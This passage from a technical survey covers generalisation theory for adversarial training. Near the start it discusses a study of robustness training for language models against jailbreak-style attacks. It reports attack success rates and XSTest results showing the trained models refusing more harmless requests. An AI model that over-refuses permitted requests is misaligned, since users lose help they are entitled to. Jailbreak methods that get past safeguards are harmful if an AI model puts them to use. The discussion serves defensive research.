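With 100 behaviours, the standard error of each figure is at most five points, so chance does not explain the differences. But nearly all of the advantage comes from inpainting, which draws its prompts from the same kind of generator as DAT's training data. On Llama3-8B, the success rates of the other four attacks add up to 17% for CAT and 18% for DAT, so without inpainting neither model would have failed on more than 18 behaviours. Inpainting prompts transfer well between language models, which supports the claim that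 they reflect weaknesses in the training data these models share, but does not show that they resemble what real users write.

When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of inpainting on Llama3-8B fell from 54% to 22%. They take this as evidence that DAT brings the two risks closer together. But in their control experiment, training on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts left a success rate of 61%, higher than with a single effective prompt. This suggests that the selection in step 3, which works like a second adversary by picking the worst wording, matters more than the number of prompts.

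Their theorem does not cover this selection. It assumes a loss between −M and M and compares two expectations, one over real prompts and one over generated prompts for the same harmful responses. If the average total variation distance between the two kinds of prompts is τ, the risks differ by at most 2Mτ. This is the mismatch term from the discussion of generated images. Nobody has measured τ here. The theorem also does not account for the error from using only 1,600 prompts. Since Hu and colleagues put no effective limit on the size of δ and restrict only the number of attack steps, their robust risk has no fixed perturbation set in practice.

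Training for robustness also made the models less useful. On XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, DAT lowered the score of Llama3-8B from 0.66 to 0.46 and that of Qwen2.5-14B from 0.75 to 0.46. CAT lowered Llama3-8B's score by the same amount, so the loss for that model is not specific to DAT.

The study doesn't report attack success rates on the training behaviours, so it doesn't measure the gap. A direct test would be to run the same five attacks against both CAT and DAT, on the 100 training behaviours and on held-out behaviours from the same collection. If the explanation is right, CAT should do much better on the training prompts than on new wordings of the same requests, and DAT should reduce that difference without doing worse on the training prompts.

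## Bounding the gap for every parameter in a class

### Uniform convergence

A test set measures the gap of one network after training, but a theorem can bound the gap before training starts. It does this by bounding sup_θ [R(θ) − R̂_S(θ)], the largest gap in the class, which the gap at θ̂ cannot exceed. If uniform convergence holds, this largest gap shrinks to zero as n grows.

The easiest case is a class with finitely many parameter settings. For a fixed θ and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the gap exceeds t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Adding up these probabilities over all |Θ| settings shows that, with probability at least 1 − η, every θ satisfies

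R(θ) − R̂_S(θ) ≤ √( (log|Θ| + log(1/η)) / (2n) )

This bound does not depend on the adversary, because Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the loss lie between 0 and 1, as the worst-case 0-1 loss does. But the bound is useless for networks. The CIFAR-10 network that memorised random labels has 1.65 million parameters. At 32 bits each, they have about 2 to the power of 52.8 million possible settings. With 50,000 images, the bound is then about 19, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1.

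Counting parameter settings makes the bound looser than necessary, because many settings give almost the same losses. Most later theory therefore measures how much the losses on the sample can vary as the parameters change.

### Rademacher complexity

Let G be a set of functions of an example, such as the adversarial losses of all classifiers in a class. Let s₁, …, sₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. The Rademacher complexity of G on the sample S is

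Rad_S(G) = E_s [ sup_{g∈G} (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ g(xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The Rademacher complexity of G is large if, for most patterns of signs, G contains a function that is high where the sign is positive and low where it is negative. A single function has complexity zero, because its values average to zero when multiplied by random signs. A class that can produce every pattern of 0-1 losses on the sample has complexity 1/2.

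To see what this has to do with the gap, imagine a second sample of n fresh examples whose average loss stands in for R(θ). Both samples come from D, so exchanging the i-th example of one for the i-th example of the other changes nothing on average. Random exchanges put a random sign in front of each difference in loss. The largest difference between the two averages is then, in expectation, at most twice the expected complexity, once for each sample. For losses between 0 and B, the resulting bound holds for all θ at once with probability at least 1 − η:

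R(θ) ≤ R̂_S(θ) + 2 Rad_S(G_adv) + 3B √( log(2/η) / (2n) )

Here G_adv is the set of adversarial losses. With B = 1, n = 60,000 and η = 0.05, the last term is 0.017, so the bound depends mainly on the complexity. If the class contains networks that can fit any labels, twice the complexity is 1 and the bound gives no information about the error. To get a useful bound, we have to restrict the class, usually by limiting the size of the weights.

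### Linear scores under an ℓ∞ adversary

Yin and colleagues worked out the complexity for two classes and a linear score w·x with ‖w‖_p ≤ W. If the slope of a loss φ(m) never exceeds *a* in size, applying φ multiplies the complexity by at most *a*, so it is enough to study the margins. Let G₀ be the set of clean margins y w·x and G_ε the set of robust margins y w·x − ε‖w‖₁. With 1/p + 1/q = 1, the theorem states that

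max{ Rad_S(G₀), c·εW d^(1/q)/√n } ≤ Rad_S(G_ε) ≤ Rad_S(G₀) + εW d^(1/q)/√n

where c is a positive constant that depends on none of the other quantities. The upper bound takes four steps.

1. By definition, Rad_S(G_ε) = (1/n) E_s sup_w [ Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁ Σᵢ sᵢ ].
2. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. The first part gives Rad_S(G₀), and the second is at most ε/n times the largest ‖w‖₁ times E|Σᵢ sᵢ|.
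3. By Hölder's inequality, ‖w‖₁ ≤ d^(1/q)‖w‖_p ≤ W d^(1/q).
4. The signs are independent with mean zero, so (Σᵢ sᵢ)² has mean n, and E|Σᵢ sᵢ| is at most √n.

*Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2019) obtained an extra term half as large. The second part in step 1 can be positive only when Σᵢ sᵢ is negative, which removes half of the average.

The lower bound follows from comparing a pattern of signs with its opposite. If we also replace w by −w, the term w·xᵢ keeps its value and the ε term changes sign. The average of the two suprema is at least the supremum of the average, in which the ε terms cancel, so Rad_S(G_ε) ≥ Rad_S(G₀). For the part with d, take a w whose coordinates all have size W/d^(1/p), so that ‖w‖₁ = W d^(1/q). When Σᵢ sᵢ is negative, either w or −w makes the first part non-negative, and the second part contributes εW d^(1/q)|Σᵢ sᵢ|. When it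 is positive, w = 0 gives zero. Since E|Σᵢ sᵢ| is at least √(n/2), c can be 0.35. (The proof by Yin and colleagues treats one inequality as an equality, but this argument does not need that step.)

The table gives the extra term for ε = 0.1, d = 784 and n = 60,000, the size of MNIST. The last two columns use the smallest W that allows a classifier with 784 weights of 1/784.

| Limit on | Extra term, W = 1 | W for equal weights | Extra term with that W |
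|---|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖₁ (p = 1) | 0.0004 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| ‖w‖₂ (p = 2) | 0.011 | 0.036 | 0.0004 |
| ‖w‖_∞ (p = ∞) | 0.32 | 0.0013 | 0.0004 |

In every row, the extra term is ε/√n times the largest ℓ1 norm in the class. The entry in the second column is 784 times larger for the ℓ∞ limit than for the ℓ1 limit because W = 1 admits different classifiers in each row. Under the ℓ∞ limit, all 784 weights can equal 1, which gives an ℓ1 norm of 784. An ℓ1 limit therefore helps only if some classifier within it fits the data.

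The extra term can also be small compared with the clean one. For p = 2, the clean complexity is at most W/√n times the Euclidean length of the inputs, and the adversary adds at most W/√n times ε√d. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, ε√d is 1.74, while an image with every colour value at 0.5 has length 27.7. For a given W, the adversary therefore adds about 6% to the bound. This is far too little to explain why measured robust gaps are several times the clean ones.

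### Whether the lower bound applies to the gap

Yin and colleagues conclude from their lower bound on the complexity that generalisation is at least as hard under attack as without one, and that for p > 1 it unavoidably gets harder as d grows. However, the gap can behave differently from the complexity. For a given w, the attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, on training and fresh examples alike. This amount cancels when we subtract the sample average from the expectation, as it did for the linear loss in the Gaussian example. The largest gap in the average margin is therefore the same with and without an adversary, even though the complexity is higher with one.

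The step from complexity to gap relies on a general result that the two agree up to constant factors and an error of about 1/√n times the largest mean of any function in the class. The means of the robust margins include −ε‖w‖₁, so this error is as large as the term in dispute. With a loss that is not linear in the margin, an adversary can still widen the gap, and in the Gaussian example it more than tripled the gap in 0-1 error. But the theorem does not prove that the gap must widen or that the widening must grow with d.

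### Several classes, and the tests on MNIST

For K classes, Yin and colleagues limit each row of weights to ‖w_k‖_p ≤ W and use the ramp loss with width ρ. With probability at least 1 − η, the adversarial error of every such classifier is at most the sum of

- the fraction of training examples whose robust margin is ρ or less,
- (4WK/ρ) · [ ε√K d^(1/q)/√n + (1/n) Σ_y E_s ‖Σ_{i: yᵢ=y} sᵢxᵢ‖_q ],
- 3√(log(2/η)/(2n)).

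The published theorem has 2 in place of 4, but its proof gives 4. Raising ρ shrinks the second term but causes more training examples to count as failures. The second term depends on W and ρ only through the ratio W/ρ, so multiplying all weights by a constant and adjusting ρ to match changes nothing.

With ten classes, W = ρ = 1 and the other values as before, the part of the second term that contains ε is 0.05 for p = 1 and 1.4 for p = 2. The value for p = 2 alone exceeds any possible error. Most of the increase over the two-class case comes from the factor K√K, which is about 32.

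Their experiments trained linear classifiers on 1,000 random MNIST images, a small sample chosen to make the gap easy to see. The training objective was the worst-case cross-entropy plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. Over ten runs for each pair of ε and λ, the robust gap fell as λ rose. The gap also fell as λ rose for a four-layer network trained with PGD on the full training set. On CIFAR-10, however, the ℓ1 penalty that Rice and colleagues tried gave a higher robust test error than early stopping.

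A second experiment varied the number of pixels without changing the Euclidean length of any image. It used the original images with d = 784, smaller ones with d = 196 and larger ones with d = 3,136, and the robust gap grew with d. For linear classifiers, however, enlarging the images is equivalent to strengthening the attack on the originals. Each pixel with value *a* becomes four pixels with value *a*/2. Giving each of these four pixels half the old weight keeps the score the same but doubles ‖w‖₁. A change of ε on the larger images therefore lowers every margin as much as a change of 2ε on the originals. The comparison between 784 and 3,136 pixels shows that the gap grows with the strength of the attack. Testing for a separate effect of dimension would require a different experiment.

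### Deep networks

For deep networks, the usual proofs handle one layer at a time. With the earlier layers fixed, the training images supply fixed inputs to the next layer, and one bounds how much that layer's weights can change its output. Under attack, these inputs are no longer fixed, because the worst δᵢ depends on all the weights, including those of layers the proof has not yet reached. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main obstacle.

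Khim and Loh get around this problem by giving the adversary more freedom than it has. They treat a network as a tree with one branch for each path from the first layer to the output, and let the adversary change the input differently on each path. The worst change for each path then has a formula, as it does for a linear score. In the small network from the interval-bound example, the adversary can lower x for the first hidden unit and raise it for the second. This gives a margin of −0.1, the same as the interval method, although the true robust margin is 0.1.

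The complexity of these transformed networks grows with the square root of the depth and depends on a product of weight norms over the layers, but it does not depend explicitly on width or input dimension. The result bounds R(θ) by the training average of the transformed loss plus the complexity term, and that average can be much higher than R̂_S(θ). Xiao and colleagues object that such a bound does not limit the robust generalisation gap. It is still a valid guarantee for fresh data when the transformed training loss is small. Yin and colleagues take a similar route for networks with one hidden layer, using a convex relaxation in place of the tree. Their bound does not depend polynomially on d if the sum of the absolute values of the first layer's weights is bounded.

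Other work bounds the complexity of the true adversarial loss. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) does this for two-layer networks by analysing the optimal attack directly. *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, 2022) covers deep networks by replacing the perturbation set around each training example with a fine grid of points. The grid does not depend on θ, so the standard arguments apply to the enlarged sample. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of this number.

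Xiao and colleagues avoid both the formula for the attack and the grid of inputs. Let g_θ(δ) be the loss of one network on an altered example and g_θ′(δ) that of another. Their key lemma says that some allowed change δ̄ satisfies

| max_δ g_θ(δ) − max_δ g_θ′(δ) | ≤ | g_θ(δ̄) − g_θ′(δ̄) |

To prove it, suppose θ has the higher maximum, and let δ̄ be the change that attains it. The maximum for θ′ is at least g_θ′(δ̄), so the two maxima cannot differ by more than the losses differ at δ̄. Two networks with nearly equal weights have close losses at every allowed input, so their adversarial losses are also close. A fine grid of weight settings can then represent the whole class, and the logarithm of the grid's size bounds the complexity.

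For J layers of at most N units, weight matrices with Frobenius norms of at most a₁, …, a_J, inputs of length at most b and an ℓ2 adversary, the complexity is at most a constant times

(b + ε) N √(J log J) · a₁a₂⋯a_J / √n

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An ℓ∞ adversary adds a factor of √d, with b now measured in the max norm. For two layers, the bound improves on that of Awasthi, Frank and Mohri by a factor of √(log n). Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for a suitable activation function and data set, but it lacks the factors for width and depth, so it is unknown whether those factors are necessary.

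### How large the bounds are

These bounds are far from practical use, even for a small network. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, with n = 60,000 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. The multiclass version of the bound, including its constants, limits the complexity to about 2,300 · a₁a₂/ρ. Even if a₁a₂/ρ were 1, the bound on the gap would be about 4,600, and bringing it below 1 would take more than a trillion training images.

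For the larger VGG networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the bounds exceed 10⁹. The measured gaps for one of them, VGG-19, are ordinary by comparison:

| VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean images | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| PGD training, clean images | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| PGD training, attacked images | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

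Xiao and colleagues argue that the bounds still explain the order of these gaps. Across 88 networks, they found that the product of weight norms divided by the margin was consistently larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. This fits the increase from 10 to 26 points in the clean gap. They attribute the further increase to 59 points to the larger constant in the adversarial bound. That comparison is weaker because the clean bound comes from a different proof and has no factor N. If we set ε = 0 in the adversarial bound, its constant is still about N√(log J) times the clean one, so most of the difference comes from the method of proof, not the attack.

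Stronger weight decay lowered the weight norms and the gap, but it also worsened the fit to the training data, and at a decay of 10⁻² training failed completely. Xiao and colleagues hypothesise that networks may need large weights to fit attacked images at all.

### Bounds that do not grow with the network

Intuitively, a larger network should not be more vulnerable to attack if its loss is no more sensitive to small changes in the input. The adversarial loss on an example equals its clean loss plus the largest increase that an allowed change can cause. If the loss rises by at most *a* per unit of distance, this increase lies between 0 and *a*ε. The adversarial complexity then exceeds the clean one by at most *a*ε/2, whatever the network's depth or width. But this bound does not shrink as n grows, and for linear scores it is √n times as large as Khim and Loh's extra term.

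*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) refines this approach by bounding the increase in loss as a function of the distance t that an input may move. A straight line *a* · t is always a valid bound, but it can be far too high for large t. Chu instead uses the lowest concave curve that stays above the actual increase. For example, a sigmoid has a maximum slope of 1/4, so the straight line gives a bound of 2 at t = 8, although a sigmoid never changes by more than 1. The concave curve gives 0.96. The advantage disappears for small t, where the two bounds are nearly equal (both are about 0.025 at t = 0.1). Chu derives such curves layer by layer, including for attention and normalisation layers.

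From this, Chu bounds the difference between adversarial and clean complexity with no explicit dependence on depth, width or the diameter of the data, and reports a classification experiment in which the difference did not grow sharply with depth, width or dimension. The bound covers only the extra complexity due to the attack, so the clean complexity can still be too large for a useful generalisation bound. Chu also notes that the related worst-case generalisation bound loses the usual 1/√n rate. It depends on the Wasserstein distance between the sample and D, which shrinks only as n^(−1/d). With n = 60,000 and d = 784, n^(−1/d) is 0.986, so the sample size hardly matters.

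The same exponent appears in the law of robustness, a group of results on how smooth a function can be if it fits noisy labels with error below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) showed, under assumptions about how the inputs spread out, that a smooth function needs on the order of nd parameters to fit this closely, although about n are enough if it need not be smooth. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) showed that, for any distribution on a bounded region, the predictions of a function that fits this closely must somewhere change by at least a constant times n^(1/d) per unit of distance.

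More and colleagues connect this law to robust generalisation for regression with squared loss. Their lower bound on the gap, given earlier, implies that a smooth function that fits the noise must have a large robust gap. The Rademacher bound then implies that the class of such functions is complex. To bound this complexity from above, they observe that the worst squared error near x occurs at either the highest or the lowest prediction within distance ε. Both, as functions of x, are as smooth as the original predictor, so an adversary of any strength at most doubles their bound on the complexity and leaves the order n^(1/d) unchanged. For n = 60,000 and d = 784, however, n^(1/d) is only 1.014, so the law in this form barely constrains an image classifier.

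More and colleagues also consider only functions with a small expected squared adversarial loss. Their lower bound on the steepness L of such functions depends on ε, and they conclude that the attack does change the order of L. But the bound gets weaker as ε grows. A function that meets their conditions at some ε also meets them at ε = 0, because its clean loss is never higher than its adversarial loss, so the stronger bound for ε = 0 applies to it too. The dependence on ε therefore comes from the proof and does not show that less steep functions suffice.

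### When minimising the empirical adversarial risk fails

The VC dimension, a different measure of complexity, applies to any set of two-class classifiers. It is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. Lines in the plane, for example, can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but never four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Without an adversary, a finite VC dimension guarantees uniform convergence, so empirical risk minimisation works for every distribution given enough data.

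With an adversary, this guarantee fails. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no learner can robustly learn if it has to return a member of the class. For a sample of n examples, the construction goes as follows:

1. Take 3n inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap, all with label +1.
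2. For every way of choosing n of these inputs, create one classifier. It predicts −1 at a single point in the perturbation set of each chosen input and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers share any of these points.
3. Pick one classifier in secret, and let D be uniform over the 2n inputs on which it is robustly correct.

The VC dimension is at most 1. To label two points in all four ways, some classifier would have to predict −1 at both. Those points would then belong to that classifier alone, so no other classifier could predict −1 at just one of them. But the adversarial errors are much richer than the predictions, because any n of the 3n inputs can be the ones on which a classifier fails.

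The learner sees at most n different inputs and can easily find a classifier that is robustly correct on all of them, so its empirical adversarial risk is zero. But this classifier fails on n unseen inputs, and the learner cannot tell from the sample which unseen inputs belong to D. On average, at least half of these failures fall within D, so the adversarial error is at least n/2 out of 2n inputs, or 25%. The failure is not due to noise, because the secretly chosen classifier has no adversarial error on D. A larger sample does not help in general, because the construction works for every n, and Montasser and colleagues combine the cases into a single class.

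The classifier that always predicts +1 would have solved the problem, but it is not in the class. More generally, the same paper proves that a learner who may go outside the class can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension. The method trains many classifiers on small parts of the sample and takes a weighted majority vote, which need not belong to the class. The paper's bound on the number of examples this method needs can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. The classifiers in the counterexample would not be used in practice, but they show that a finite VC dimension does not guarantee that adversarial training will generalise.

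Linear classifiers do not have this problem. With an offset b, the worst allowed change causes an error when y(w·x + b) ≤ ε‖w‖_*. For given w and b, this condition is linear in yx and y, so the adversarial errors are hardly more complex than the clean ones. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) proved that the VC dimension of the adversarial losses is d + 1 for any norm, the same as without an attack. Yin and colleagues point out that this result gives no reason to expect the large robust gaps seen in experiments.

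### A distribution where robustness needs more data

VC bounds hold for every distribution, so they can hide a large difference between the numbers of examples needed for low clean error and low adversarial error on a particular one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two equally common Gaussian classes with means +μ and −μ. The length of μ is √d, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of at most a small constant times d^(1/4), and the adversary has a fixed ℓ∞ limit ε. A single training example is enough for low clean error, while a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for low adversarial error. When σ is of the largest allowed order and μ is random, no learning algorithm can reduce this number by more than roughly a logarithmic factor.

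The averaging classifier ŵ from the earlier example shows where √d comes from. Suppose each coordinate of μ is +1 or −1. The useful part of the score, ŵ·μ, is about d. With few examples, each coordinate of ŵ is mostly noise of size σ/√n, so ‖ŵ‖₁ is about 0.8dσ/√n. The adversary lowers the margin by ε‖ŵ‖₁, so the average robust margin is positive only if √n exceeds about 0.8εσ. The required n is proportional to ε²σ², which becomes ε²√d when σ grows as d^(1/4). The clean margin is about √(dn)/σ² standard deviations. With the same growth in σ, it does not shrink as d grows, so one example can be enough without an attack.

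For d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, the formulas from the earlier example give these errors:

| Training examples | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | about 71% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | about 0.4% |

A classifier trained on four examples is nearly perfect on unperturbed inputs, but the adversary can make it misclassify most of them. Training on ten examples makes it robust. Ten is far smaller than the VC dimension, d + 1 = 10,001, on which a bound that holds for all distributions must depend.

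The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the type of classifier. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate of the clean input is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values before classifying removes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that does this needs no extra data to be robust to such changes.

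## Bounding the gap for the parameters that training returns

### Stability

For a network that can fit any labels, a bound on the largest gap over all θ gives no information, however short the training. A bound that depends on the training procedure can take short training into account. Before the first step, θ̂ does not depend on the sample, so the expected gap is zero. After a few small steps, no single example can have influenced θ̂ much, so the expected gap is still small.

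Write z for an example (x, y), G(θ; z) for its adversarial loss and θ̂(S) for the parameters that the procedure returns from S. The procedure is uniformly stable with constant s if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example, and for every example z,

E[ G(θ̂(S); z) − G(θ̂(S′); z) ] ≤ s

The expectation is over the procedure's own random choices, such as the order of the examples. Uniform stability implies that the expected gap is at most s:

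1. Draw a fresh example z′ from D, and let Sᵢ be the sample S with zᵢ replaced by z′. Since θ̂(S) does not depend on z′, its expected population risk is E[G(θ̂(S); z′)].
2. Both zᵢ and z′ come from D, so exchanging them changes no expectation. Hence E[G(θ̂(S); zᵢ)] = E[G(θ̂(Sᵢ); z′)].
3. Averaging over i, the expected gap equals (1/n) Σᵢ E[G(θ̂(S); z′) − G(θ̂(Sᵢ); z′)], and each term is at most s.

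The equation in step 3 is exact, so it must reproduce the gap of 4 in the linear loss from the earlier Gaussian example, where ŵ is the average of 25 vectors yᵢxᵢ. Including z′ in the sample in place of zᵢ lowers the loss on z′ by an average of (E‖x′‖² − E[yᵢxᵢ·y′x′])/25 = (104 − 4)/25 = 4. (The adversary's term cancels, as before.)

Yet this procedure is not uniformly stable, because a Gaussian input can have an arbitrarily large norm, so replacing one can change a loss by any amount. On-average stability only requires the change to be small on average over samples from D, and the same proof applies.

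### Why the maximum makes training less stable

In 2016 Hardt, Recht and Singer bounded the stability of ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Suppose that the loss is convex in θ, that its slope is at most L, and that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance in θ. Two runs of SGD, one on S and one on S′, use the examples in the same order. When both runs use the same example, a step of size α ≤ 1/β cannot move them further apart. At each step there is a probability of 1/n that their examples differ, in which case the distance between the runs grows by at most 2αL. After T steps, the expected distance is at most 2αLT/n, so the expected gap is at most 2αL²T/n.

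The first part of this argument fails for the adversarial loss. Suppose the model has a single parameter θ and the linear loss −yθx, and the example has x = 0 and y = 1. The adversarial loss is then ε|θ|. As θ crosses zero from below, the worst δ jumps from ε to −ε and the gradient jumps from −ε to ε. With ε = 0.1 and step size α = 0.1, one gradient step moves two runs from θ = 0.001 and θ = −0.001 to −0.009 and 0.009. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018, even though both runs used the same example.

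The inner maximum removes only the smoothness of the loss. If the clean loss is convex in θ, so is the adversarial loss, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. If the clean loss is smooth but not convex, the adversarial loss is weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖² makes it convex. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) points out that the inner maximum in TRADES also makes the TRADES loss non-smooth.

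In their 2022 stability analysis, Xiao and colleagues limit the size of these jumps. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two parameter settings with worst changes δ₁ and δ₂. By Danskin's theorem, the gradients of G are those of the loss at x + δ₁ and x + δ₂. Moving from θ₁ to θ₂ with δ₁ fixed changes the gradient by at most β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Then moving from δ₁ to δ₂ changes it by at most β_x‖δ₁ − δ₂‖, where β_x measures how fast the gradient in θ varies with the input. Since δ₁ and δ₂ are at most 2ε apart,

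‖∇G(θ₁) − ∇G(θ₂)‖ ≤ β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + κ, with κ = 2β_xε

This property is called approximate smoothness. In the one-parameter example, β_x is 1 and the gradient jumps by 2ε, so κ cannot be smaller in general.

### The bound for stochastic gradient descent

With approximate smoothness, a step on the same example can move two runs apart by up to ακ. Adding this to the earlier argument gives, for convex losses and a constant step size,

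expected gap ≤ LαT · (κ + 2L/n)

The term with 2L/n is the same as in ordinary training and shrinks as n grows. The term with κ does not shrink with n, but it disappears at ε = 0. With L = 1 and n = 50,000, 2L/n is 0.00004, so even a small κ dominates. If the attack is inexact, the bound has the same form with a larger ε.

Part of the κ term is an artefact of the proof. The two runs are identical until they reach the example that differs, and if T is much smaller than n they probably never reach it. For a loss between 0 and B, the expected gap is therefore at most BT/n, whatever ε is. This bound is useful only within the first pass through the data. For linear classifiers whose weights stay within a fixed norm, however, the Rademacher bound shrinks as 1/√n for any number of steps. The gap must then vanish as n grows, although the stability bound allows it to persist.

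Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for some convex losses and some pair of samples, the expected distance between the two runs' parameters is at least of order κα√T + LαT/n. Parameters that are far apart can have equal losses, so this lower bound does not prove that the gap is large.

For non-convex losses, they assume step sizes of at most 1/(βt) at step t, and their bound has a term of about LκT/β for large n. In the convex case, the same step sizes would give a term proportional to log T instead of T. Convexity therefore matters more than they suggest when they remark that it makes no major difference.

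### What the bound explains about robust overfitting

A bound on the excess risk also needs the optimisation error, which falls as training continues. Let D₀ be the distance from the starting point to the best parameters. For convex losses, the sum of the two bounds is

LκαT + 2L²αT/n + D₀²/(αT) + L²α

This sum falls and then rises as T increases, reaching its minimum at T = D₀ / (α√(Lκ + 2L²/n)). With L = D₀ = 1, α = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the best stopping time is about 15,800 steps without an adversary and about 1,000 steps with κ = 0.01. Xiao and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for robust overfitting and the success of early stopping. They also show that averaging the parameters over the run halves the bound on the gap, because the distance between the two runs grows gradually.

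To test the dependence on ε and T, they trained an 18-layer residual network with a constant step size of 0.01 and ε between 2/255 and 10/255. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, robust test accuracy fell faster late in training when ε was larger. The fall was nearly proportional to T for small ε and closer to √T for large ε, in line with their upper and lower bounds.

The bound on the gap fits the timing less well. In their other runs on these data sets, the step size was 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. The bound depends on the sum of the step sizes, and 95% of that sum accumulates in the first 100 epochs. But robust test accuracy began to fall at around epoch 100, when the bound almost stops growing. The bound must therefore leave out some effect of small steps.

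A more basic limitation is that an upper bound can fall and then rise without the risk doing the same. The networks in these experiments also have neither convex losses nor smooth activation functions. The analysis is consistent with the effect of ε on robust overfitting but does not establish its cause.

### Other stability analyses

The earlier paper *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) avoids the κ term by assuming that the adversary's objective is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The worst δ is then unique and moves gradually with θ. If the learner's problem is also strongly convex, with constant μ, and the inner problem is solved exactly at each step, the expected gap is at most 2L²/(μn) for any number of steps. But the assumption of strong concavity fails even for linear classifiers, because their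 cross-entropy is convex in the input. The paper's general setting also has one adversarial variable shared by all examples, whereas adversarial training has a separate δ for each.

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, treated the adversarial loss as a general non-smooth convex function. Their bound, of order L²α(√T + T/n), does not depend on ε, so it stays large even when the attack becomes negligible. On long runs, however, it is the smaller of the two bounds. Leaving constants aside, √T · L falls below Tκ once T exceeds (L/κ)². With L = 1 and κ = 0.01, this takes 10,000 steps, or about 26 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Xing et al. also proposed adding noise during training to counter the non-smoothness.

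Neither bound changes if the data become easier or harder to learn while the constants stay the same. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, use on-average stability to bring the variance of the gradients under D and the excess risk at the starting point into the bound. For convex losses, both quantities appear only in terms divided by n. The term LκαT is unchanged, so on a large sample they hardly affect the bound unless ε is close to zero.

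Their non-convex bound replaces β with a quantity γ ≤ β that depends on the curvature at the starting point. With step sizes c/t, it is proportional to

(1/n) · (2cL² + ncκL)^(1/(1+cγ)) · (rT)^(cγ/(1+cγ))

where r is the expected population risk of the trained parameters. Wang and colleagues state that for one pass, with T about n, this shrinks as n^(−1/(1+cγ)). That is true at ε = 0. For a fixed ε above zero, the n next to κ cancels the decline, and the bound levels off unless r itself falls.

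In their experiments with an 18-layer residual network, the gap grew with ε and was already large at ε = 2/255. They also poisoned CIFAR-100, altering the training and test images to prevent adversarial training from making the network robust. Stronger poisoning reduced both the gap and the robust test accuracy, so here too a smaller gap did not mean a better classifier.

In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) study K agents that each train on N examples and repeatedly average their parameters with their neighbours'. For convex losses, they obtain the bound of Xiao and colleagues with n = KN. This bound holds even for isolated agents, because it compares an agent's risk with the average loss over all agents' data, most of which an isolated agent has not trained on.

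They assume that the inner maximum has a unique solution. For logistic regression under an ℓ2 limit, the worst change is −εyw/‖w‖₂, which is unique and continuous except at w = 0. Their simulation used ten agents with ten examples each in 200 dimensions. The gap grew with ε and with the number of steps, consistent with the bound. It was also smaller when all agents were connected than when they were isolated, which the bound does not reflect.

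| Analysis | Order of the bound | Loss as a function of θ | Inner maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farnia and Ozdaglar | L²/(μn) | Strongly convex | Strongly concave, exact |
| Xing and colleagues | L²α√T + L²αT/n | Convex | Concavity not required |
| Xiao and colleagues | LκαT + L²αT/n | Convex; separate non-convex bound | Concavity not required, may be inexact |
| Wang and colleagues | LκαT + data-dependent terms/n | Convex; separate non-convex bound | Concavity not required, exact |
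| Hosseini and colleagues | LκαT + L²αT/(KN) | Convex | Unique, exact |

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds also depend on the trained parameters, but they apply to a distribution over parameters. One fixes a distribution P before seeing the data, trains the network, and then adds random noise u to θ̂, which gives a second distribution Q. The bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q ‖ P), so it is small if the noisy parameters are fairly likely under P.

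Neyshabur and colleagues showed how to get back from Q to the single network f_θ̂. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every score by less than ρ/4 on every input. Then, with probability at least 1 − η over samples, the error of f_θ̂ exceeds the fraction of training examples with margin ρ or less by at most

4 √( (KL(Q ‖ P) + log(6n/η)) / (n − 1) )

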